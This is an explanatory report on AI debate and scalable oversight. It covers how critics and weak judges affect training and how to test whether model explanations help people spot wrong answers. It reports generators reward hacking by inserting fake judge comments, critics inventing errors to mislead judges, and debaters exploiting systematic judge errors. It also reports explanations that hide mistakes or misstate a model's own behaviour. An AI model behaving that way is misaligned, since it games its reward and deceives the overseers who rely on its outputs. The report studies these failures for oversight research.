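Yet the generator's accuracy kept rising and ended higher than it did without a critic. This can happen because the training compares several solutions to the same problem and favours those that score above average. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of right solutions and 50% of wrong ones, and a harsh critic lowers these figures to 40% and 10%. The gap is still 30 percentage points, so the generator still learns to produce right solutions. The judge's balanced accuracy is 65% in both cases. But if 90% of the solutions are right, its overall accuracy drops from 77% to 45%. Wells and colleagues tracked overall accuracy, so part of the decline they saw may have come from the judge becoming stricter, not from it getting worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

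A trick by the generator does more damage to its own learning. If one solution includes a fake comment from the judge and the others don't, that solution gets a higher reward, and training makes the generator use the trick more often.

An experiment at Google DeepMind also suggests that a generator can learn from a badly misled judge. The researchers told the generator to give wrong answers and the critic to mislead the weakened judge. The generator soon ignored this instruction and tried to solve the problems, because that was an easier way to win. The critic kept inventing errors and the judge often believed it, but the generator's peak accuracy was about the same as in ordinary debates.

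Wells and colleagues suggest penalising the critic when the generator shows that an attack is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. They treat the gain in accuracy as preliminary because they ran each version only once and had put more work into the instructions for debate than into those for the comparison without a critic.

Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train a critic to bring the judge to the correct verdict, but the critic improved slowly. When they rewarded the same model only for classifying solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do so reasonably well. So the model could recognise many errors that it struggled to make the judge see.

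### Does the critic need training?

The May 2026 paper *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, which is separate from the work of Wells and colleagues, involved no training. It tested five pairings of models. A critic helped in three of them, reducing the share of wrong solutions that the judge endorsed by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, the judge checked the solution much less often when there was a critic, and treated the critic's objection as evidence instead of a claim to test. Extra rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

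Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, imitated training without changing any model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution. The researchers then favoured the solutions that a weaker judge scored highest, roughly as training would. On coding problems, this made the chosen solutions more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic reversed the loss of accuracy. Choosing the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made almost no further difference, which suggests that an untrained critic already provided most of the benefit.

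At Google DeepMind, by contrast, early runs with a fixed critic did no better than runs without one. Over many training steps, a generator can learn what a fixed critic always misses. Gould and colleagues' method can't reproduce this because it treats each problem separately, so tricks learned on one problem don't carry over to the next. Their main experiment covered only 28 problems. Because the models had no private space to reason, critics often announced flaws and then withdrew them, which probably made the judge doubt the real flaws they found later.

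### Juries with different blind spots

A good critic may not help if the judge consistently gets something wrong. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, identifies these systematic errors as a weak point of debate. Random mistakes tend to average out over thousands of verdicts, but a model can learn during training to find and exploit a mistake that the judge makes every time.

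Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the institute who analysed judge hacking with Kristin Witte and Elif Akata, proposes a jury as a partial remedy in the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*

A jury helps if its members make different mistakes. If seven jurors vote independently and each has a 30% chance of being wrong, the majority will be wrong only 13% of the time. But if a debater steers the argument to a point that each juror gets wrong 70% of the time, the majority will be wrong 87% of the time, more often than a single juror would be.

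AI jurors are far from independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* estimated that the errors of jurors that were copies of one model had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 for a family of small models and about 0.7 for a stronger family. At a correlation of 0.95, seven jurors provide about as much information as 1.04 independent ones (7/(1 + 6 × 0.95)). Juries that mixed model families also did worse than independent jurors would have.

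Carro and colleagues found that discussion helped mixed panels of AI judges, but their debaters had not trained against those panels. Even if a panel does well against such debaters, its judges might still share a weakness that a debater trained against them would find.

### What this means for human judges

The judges in these training experiments were all AI models, and in the main experiment the judge came from the same family as the debaters. People have different weaknesses from AI models, so a critique that keeps an AI judge accurate may not keep a human judge accurate. Mathematical errors are also unusually definite, whereas a critic may have no single wrong step to point to on a question of values or policy.

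People couldn't judge every debate used in training. A training run by Wells and colleagues used 512 debates in each of about 100 steps. At ten minutes per debate, judging them all would take one person more than 8,500 hours. Wells and colleagues expect developers to collect human verdicts on a small sample of debates and train an AI judge to match them. The AI judge could then learn any systematic error in the human verdicts.

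At Google DeepMind, training improved the generator's answers, and more accurate answers benefit even users who can't check them. But nobody tested whether people could tell the trained model's right solutions from its wrong ones. The model's instructions asked for reasoning that a less capable judge could follow, yet late in training it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The accuracy figures are based only on final answers, so a solution that reached the right number through faulty reasoning counted as a success, even though a reader who learned the method from it could get the next problem wrong.

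## How should explanations be tested for accuracy and not confidence?

However a model is trained, someone has to test whether its explanations help people judge its answers more accurately. Asking readers isn't enough, because they often call an explanation helpful when it hasn't improved their judgments. In April 2026, Zhu and colleagues proposed a standard score, v_bal, that depends only on whether readers' judgments are correct.

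### Four kinds of answer

To calculate v_bal, a judge first decides whether each answer is right without seeing any explanation. Those verdicts sort the answers into four cells. A judge then decides again with the explanations in view. If v is the share of correct verdicts in a cell the second time, then

v_bal = ¼ (v_TP + v_FN + v_TN + v_FP).

The judge first accepts or rejects each answer without seeing an explanation. Right answers are true positives (TP) if accepted and false negatives (FN) if rejected. Wrong answers are false positives (FP) if accepted and true negatives (TN) if rejected. The false positives are the errors that are hard to spot, because the judge accepted them even without an explanation.

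Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right. The table compares a reader who accepts every answer that comes with an explanation with one who uses the explanation to check each answer.

| Answer | First verdict | Number | Correct verdicts, accepts everything | Correct verdicts, checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (TP) | Accepted | 80 | 80 (1.00) | 76 (0.95) |
| Right (FN) | Rejected | 10 | 10 (1.00) | 6 (0.60) |
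| Wrong (TN) | Rejected | 4 | 0 (0.00) | 3 (0.75) |
| Wrong (FP) | Accepted | 6 | 0 (0.00) | 3 (0.50) |
| Overall accuracy | | 100 | 90% | 88% |
| v_bal | | | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The reader who accepts everything is always right in two cells and always wrong in the other two, which averages 0.5. Someone who ignored the explanations and repeated their first verdicts would also score 0.5. The reader who checks has slightly lower overall accuracy but catches six of the ten errors.

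A v_bal score above 0.5 does not prove that the explanations helped. A judge who is right 80% of the time on every kind of answer, but misjudges different ones each time, would score 0.8 on a second attempt with no explanation. So v_bal is better for comparing different explanations of the same answers than for showing that explanations are better than none.

### What raised the score

Zhu and colleagues used three small AI models as judges and took 200 questions from each of five benchmarks in mathematics and factual knowledge. They followed two other models through post-training, the stage in which a model already trained to predict text is trained to answer questions. The table shows the results for one of these two models, Tulu 3.1, on grade-school mathematics.

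| Stage | Model's accuracy | v_bal | Hard-to-spot errors caught (FP) | Other errors caught (TN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 32.4% | 0.737 | 0.703 | 0.897 |
| After imitating example answers | 65.9% | 0.854 | 0.717 | 0.872 |
| After preference training | 82.2% | 0.823 | 0.602 | 0.824 |
| Final version | 88.2% | 0.839 | 0.656 | 0.830 |

The paper concludes that post-training greatly improves accuracy but does not consistently improve v_bal. Yet in its own figures, the final version had a higher v_bal than the starting version in all eight pairings of a model and a benchmark, by 0.05 to 0.13. The gains came mostly from right answers. In all eight, judges who saw the final version's explanations accepted more of the wrong answers they would otherwise have caught.

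The drop from 0.717 to 0.602 in hard-to-spot errors caught coincided with preference training, which teaches a model to write answers that people prefer. The same measure fell in six of the eight comparisons. The researchers suggest that more fluent explanations hid the errors. But Tulu's error rate also fell at this stage, from 34% to 18%, and the questions it still got wrong were probably harder for both the model and the judges, which could also explain the drop. The figures can't separate these two causes.

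The same problem affects the comparison of seven models of different strength. On the grade-school problems, the three weakest models scored 0.76 to 0.80 on v_bal, and the four strongest scored 0.57 to 0.65. Strong models also make few errors, which leaves little to test. DeepSeek-V3 was wrong on 1.5% of the competition mathematics problems, or three questions in 200. Llama 4 Maverick was an exception to the pattern, because it answered 90% of the competition problems correctly and still had the highest v_bal on them.

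Rewriting an explanation while keeping the answer fixed makes the comparison fairer. Zhu and colleagues tried numbered steps, a formal style and a simplified one. All three lowered v_bal for every model tested on the grade-school problems, but the effects elsewhere were small and mixed. They also rewrote the answers a model was least confident about to sound unsure. This rarely raised v_bal by more than 0.02, and hedging every answer usually worked about as well, because the models' confidence predicted their errors poorly. LACIE's speaker model did better at this, but it had trained on thousands of questions with known answers.

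Adding information worked better than changing the wording. In mathematics, a model compared its solution with several alternative solutions and rewrote the explanation to point out where they disagreed. This raised v_bal by 0.02 to 0.08 for all three models on both mathematics benchmarks, but it did not consistently help with factual questions. For those, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked each claim in the explanation, and the rewritten version included notes on any that were false or impossible to verify. This raised v_bal by 0.03 to 0.09.

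Fact-checking helped surprisingly little, even though the judge could see exactly which claims a stronger model had found to be false. The notes also replaced trust in one model with trust in another. A reader who sees a note that a date is wrong still can't check the date. Comparing solutions gives a reader somewhat more to check, because they can redo the step where the solutions disagree.

### Nineteen students

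To see whether AI judges resemble people, Zhu and colleagues also recruited 19 undergraduates to judge answers to 40 competition problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answers and 80.9% when they also saw explanations.

Each student judged eight answers of each kind, so the difference is about four verdicts. Even if every verdict were independent, the uncertainty would be about nine points either way. The study therefore can't show whether explanations helped, harmed or did nothing.

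These students weren't lay judges either. They had to pass a test of spotting errors in AI solutions to take part, and their accuracy without explanations suggests they solved many of the problems themselves. The paper also reports only their overall accuracy, so it is unclear whether the explanations made them miss more errors or reject more right answers.

### A test with people

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model's explanations help patients judge answers about medicines. A sound test could go like this:

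1. Collect 60 questions whose answers specialists agree on, and drop any that patients can answer correctly in a pilot.
2. Prepare a right answer and a wrong answer to each question. Use the model's own mistakes where possible, and elsewhere tell it to defend a wrong answer as convincingly as it can.
3. Randomly assign patients to see the answers alone or the answers with explanations.
4. Show each patient four right answers and four wrong ones, each to a different question, and tell both groups that half are wrong.
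5. Ask how likely each answer is to be right, then whether the patient would accept it.
6. Record how long each judgement takes.
7. A week later, ask both groups to judge answers to new questions, without explanations.

The pilot matters because people who already know an answer don't need the explanation. Palod and colleagues also asked participants before each exam problem whether they knew the answer, and had those who said yes write it down first. But judges need some background in the subject, so the researchers chose high-school graduates. Someone who had never studied physics would find every explanation equally hard to understand.

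Pairing each question with both a right and a wrong answer keeps the hard questions from being concentrated in either group, as crossed designs did in the courtroom experiments. But this makes half the answers wrong, while in ordinary use most of a good model's answers are right, and people may check less when they expect few errors. The test therefore measures how well the explanations can help people who are alert to errors.

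Tests should report results for ordinary mistakes and deliberate deception separately. A model that gets a dose wrong by mistake may contradict itself in its explanation, whereas one instructed to defend the wrong dose will try to avoid contradictions. In a recent experiment by Jones and colleagues, either a person or an AI model argued for an assigned answer under the same instructions, and listeners were told only that they had "an advisor". Such a design can show whether the AI misleads people more than a human would, but it is hard to run. Nearly half the listeners in the AI group were meant to hear a human and were moved because no partner turned up within three minutes.

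Tests must also report results separately for correct and incorrect AI answers. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with questions from the American law-school entrance test. People agreed with 89.2% of the AI's correct predictions when they read its explanations, compared with 62.5% when they saw only the prediction. When the AI was wrong, people chose the right answer 47.5% of the time with explanations and 27.5% without them. Greater trust alone can't explain both increases. The explanations made the arguments easier to check or taught people something, which is plausible for logic questions that contain everything needed to answer them. However, the reported statistics imply only about 20 people per group, so a larger experiment should repeat the test.

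Whether an explanation helps can depend on how long it takes to read. Suppose two groups of patients check answers, half of which are wrong. One group has no explanations, spends one minute on each answer and rejects 40% of the wrong ones, while the other spends two and a half minutes reading explanations and rejects 55%. In 50 minutes, the first group checks 50 answers and catches ten errors, while the second checks 20 and catches five or six. The explanations help if every answer must be checked, but not if there are more answers than time to check them. A third group could spend two and a half minutes on each answer without explanations, to show whether the extra time alone would raise the rejection rate as much.

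The delayed questions show whether patients have learned a method for checking answers. Someone who read that a dose depends on body weight might apply this to another medicine a week later. If patients catch more errors only while an explanation is on the screen, the explanation may still be useful, but they will need one every time. Half of the new answers also have to be wrong and half correct, because patients may have learned only a general suspicion of medical advice, which would lead them to reject correct answers too.

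### Scoring confidence

The developer can score the patients' stated probabilities with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between each probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so patients can expect their best score when they state the probabilities they actually believe.

If a judge is scored on the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, lower scores are better. For a judge who believes that an answer has a 70% chance of being right, saying 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. Saying 90% gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81, or 0.25, and so does saying 50%. Without the squaring, the judge could get a better score by exaggerating, because the expected gap is 0.42 for saying 70% but only 0.30 for saying 100%.

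The table shows four readers who each judge 20 answers, half of them right.

| Probabilities the reader gives | Average Brier score | Penalty for poor calibration | Credit for discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for every answer | 0.250 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% for every answer | 0.410 | 0.160 | 0 |
| 80% for ten answers (8 right), 20% for ten (2 right) | 0.160 | 0 | 0.090 |
| 99% and 1% for the same two groups | 0.196 | 0.036 | 0.090 |

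Each score is 0.25 plus the penalty minus the credit. The penalty is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the share of answers that were right. The credit is the average squared gap between each group's share of right answers and 50%. An explanation that only persuades moves a reader from the first row towards the second, while a checkable one moves the reader towards the third.

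A developer should publish both parts, because an explanation that only teaches readers to be less sure could move them from the second row back to the first. Their score would be much better, but they would be no better at spotting errors.

Palod and colleagues paid participants 25 cents for each correct verdict, which gives people a reason to read carefully but not to report their doubts honestly. A bonus that shrinks in proportion to the Brier score would give them a reason to do both.

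### How many judgements a test needs

Suppose people reject 40% of wrong answers without explanations, and a developer wants to be able to detect a rise to 55%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, with a 5% risk of a false alarm in a two-sided test. The number of judgements each group needs is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²,

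where p₁ is 0.40, p₂ is 0.55 and p̄ is their average, 0.475. That gives (1.384 + 0.588)² / 0.0225, or about 173.

The total of 173 assumes independent judgements and counts only wrong answers, so right answers need additional judgements. Judgements by the same person aren't independent, because some people are more suspicious or careful than others. If each person judges m wrong answers and the correlation between the same person's judgements is r, the total must be multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)r.

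| Wrong answers per person | Correlation | Judgements per group | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 173 | 173 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 225 | 57 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 277 | 70 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 329 | 33 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 485 | 49 |

Palod and colleagues had about a hundred judgements of wrong answers per group, which is just enough to detect a rise from 40% to 60%, and only if the judgements are independent. Their two-sided arguments produced a rise of seven points, which would take about 735 judgements per group to detect reliably.

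Judgements of the same question are related, as are judgements by the same person. One obvious error will make every reader look perceptive, so recruiting more people can't make up for using too few questions. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, allowed for both problems by repeatedly resampling people and questions when they estimated their uncertainty.

Showing that an explanation did no harm takes even more data. If people accept 80% of right answers without explanations, a test needs about 1,000 independent judgements per group to rule out a five-point fall in that rate, and about 250 to rule out a ten-point fall. A finding of "no significant difference" for right answers in a small study is therefore usually weak evidence that the explanation did no harm.

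### Predicting the model instead of judging its answer

Another test is whether explanations help people predict what a model will do. Hase and Bansal had 32 students predict the output of two simple AI systems before and after seeing explanations. One system classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other estimated whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The systems were wrong in half the cases, so students couldn't do well just by working out the true answer.

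Only two clear improvements appeared across 2,166 responses and five kinds of explanation. Listing the features that counted for and against a prediction raised accuracy by 11 points on the income data. Showing the most similar example the system knows raised it by 9.5 points when students had to predict the effect of a change to the input. Chance alone would produce about one result that strong in the paper's 20 comparisons. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict whether they answered correctly.

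Asking people to predict a system's output tests whether they understand how it works, including how it goes wrong, rather than whether they can tell if its answer is right. In one test item, the system classified the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive, which most readers would call a mistake. The explanation showed that "funny" and "moment" had counted as positive words. Students then had to predict how the system would classify a reworded version that kept both words. With that explanation or one based on a similar review, five of six correctly predicted that the classification would still be positive, up from three of six.

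Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied the idea to 18 language models. A model might decide whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. A predictor, itself an AI model, then guesses what the first model will say about a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

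gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

The gain is the percentage reduction in errors, so a rise in accuracy from 70% to 80% is a gain of 33%. The models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's explanations of itself also helped a little more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. This suggests that a model's own explanations contain some information about it that an outsider doesn't have.

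All five predictors were wrong for between 5% and 15% of explanations. For example, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation was that it avoids intervening when both groups are the same size. But when the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

A prediction test checks whether an explanation helps people predict what a model will do next, while v_bal and the test with patients check whether it helps them judge if a claim is right. A model that openly diagnoses heart disease by age alone would do well on a prediction test. A cardiologist could use that explanation to reject the diagnosis, but a patient might not see anything wrong with it. Developers looking for hidden bias need prediction tests, and people deciding whether to act on an answer need accuracy tests.

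Developers can also train models to be more predictable. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) raised an AI predictor's performance by 35 points on questions with planted hints, but by only about two points on ordinary variations.

### Can AI judges stand in for people?

AI judges are cheap enough to rate thousands of explanations, and both v_bal and the work by Mayne and colleagues rely on them. Zhu and colleagues used Cohen's κ to measure how well their AI judges agreed with the students. κ is 0 when judges agree only as often as expected by chance, and 1 when they always agree. If two judges each accept half the answers, a κ of 0.5 means they agree on 75% of them.

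When the AI judges saw only the answers, κ was 0.065 if they replied at once and 0.481 if they could reason first. When they also saw explanations, it was about 0.5 whether or not they reasoned first. The paper calls this high agreement, but "moderate" would be more accurate. How good it is also depends on how well the students agreed with each other, which the study does not report. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, the best AI judge had a κ of 0.753 on one dataset, where people reached 0.920, and 0.620 on another, where people reached only 0.562.

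Agreement on single verdicts also matters less than agreement on whether explanations help. Hong and Roth (2026) ran a prediction test with both people and AI judges in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, so their results can be compared with the students'.

| Effect of explanations on accuracy | People | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Judging answers to competition problems | −2.7 points | +29.8 without reasoning, +5.8 with reasoning |
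| Predicting a model's answers | +2.0 points | +15 to +16 (stronger judge), +30 to +32 (weaker judge) |

In both studies, testing with AI judges alone would have made explanations look far more useful than they were to people. The second comparison is rough because the people saw only some of the material. But on the items both judged, the AI's yes-or-no predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time. The average confidence of the 28 people in that study also rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy went from 61.4% to 63.4%.

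AI models are also poor at simulating how people decide whom to trust. In an experiment reported in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026), people saw the start of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The best simulated users were off by 22.5 points on how often people relied on the AI. They were off by 8.3 points on the differences in reliance between subjects such as law and mathematics. Assuming no differences would have given an error of 4.6 points, and repeating the experiment with new people would give an error of about 3.5. The simulations used older open models, and newer ones may do better.

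A strong correlation with human scores doesn't guarantee that an AI judge is accurate. In *EuroExec* (2026), a test of business judgement, an AI judge's scores correlated well with people's, but it overrated the best models and underrated the worst. AI judges can also agree with each other but not with people. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found this when it compared several AI judges with human annotators on human-rights cases.

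AI judges are still useful for screening out poor explanations before a study and for finding the most misleading ones. Explanations meant for another AI model, such as one that monitors a system, should be tested on that model, but a developer who claims that explanations help people has to test them on people.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes having AI judges rate everything and people rate a sample, with more human ratings where the AI predicts them badly. Suppose AI judges reject 70% of 1,000 wrong answers. In a random sample of 200, they reject 72% and people reject 51%. The AI judges' higher rate in the sample suggests that its answers were slightly easier to reject than the rest, so the best estimate of the human rejection rate for all 1,000 is a little below 51%, far lower than the AI judges' 70%.

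How much human work this saves depends on how strongly the AI's verdicts correlate with people's. Even with the right weighting and unlimited AI ratings, the fraction of human judgements saved is at most the square of that correlation. Zhu's κ implies a correlation of roughly 0.5, which would save at most a quarter, so a group that needed 173 human judgements would still need about 130.
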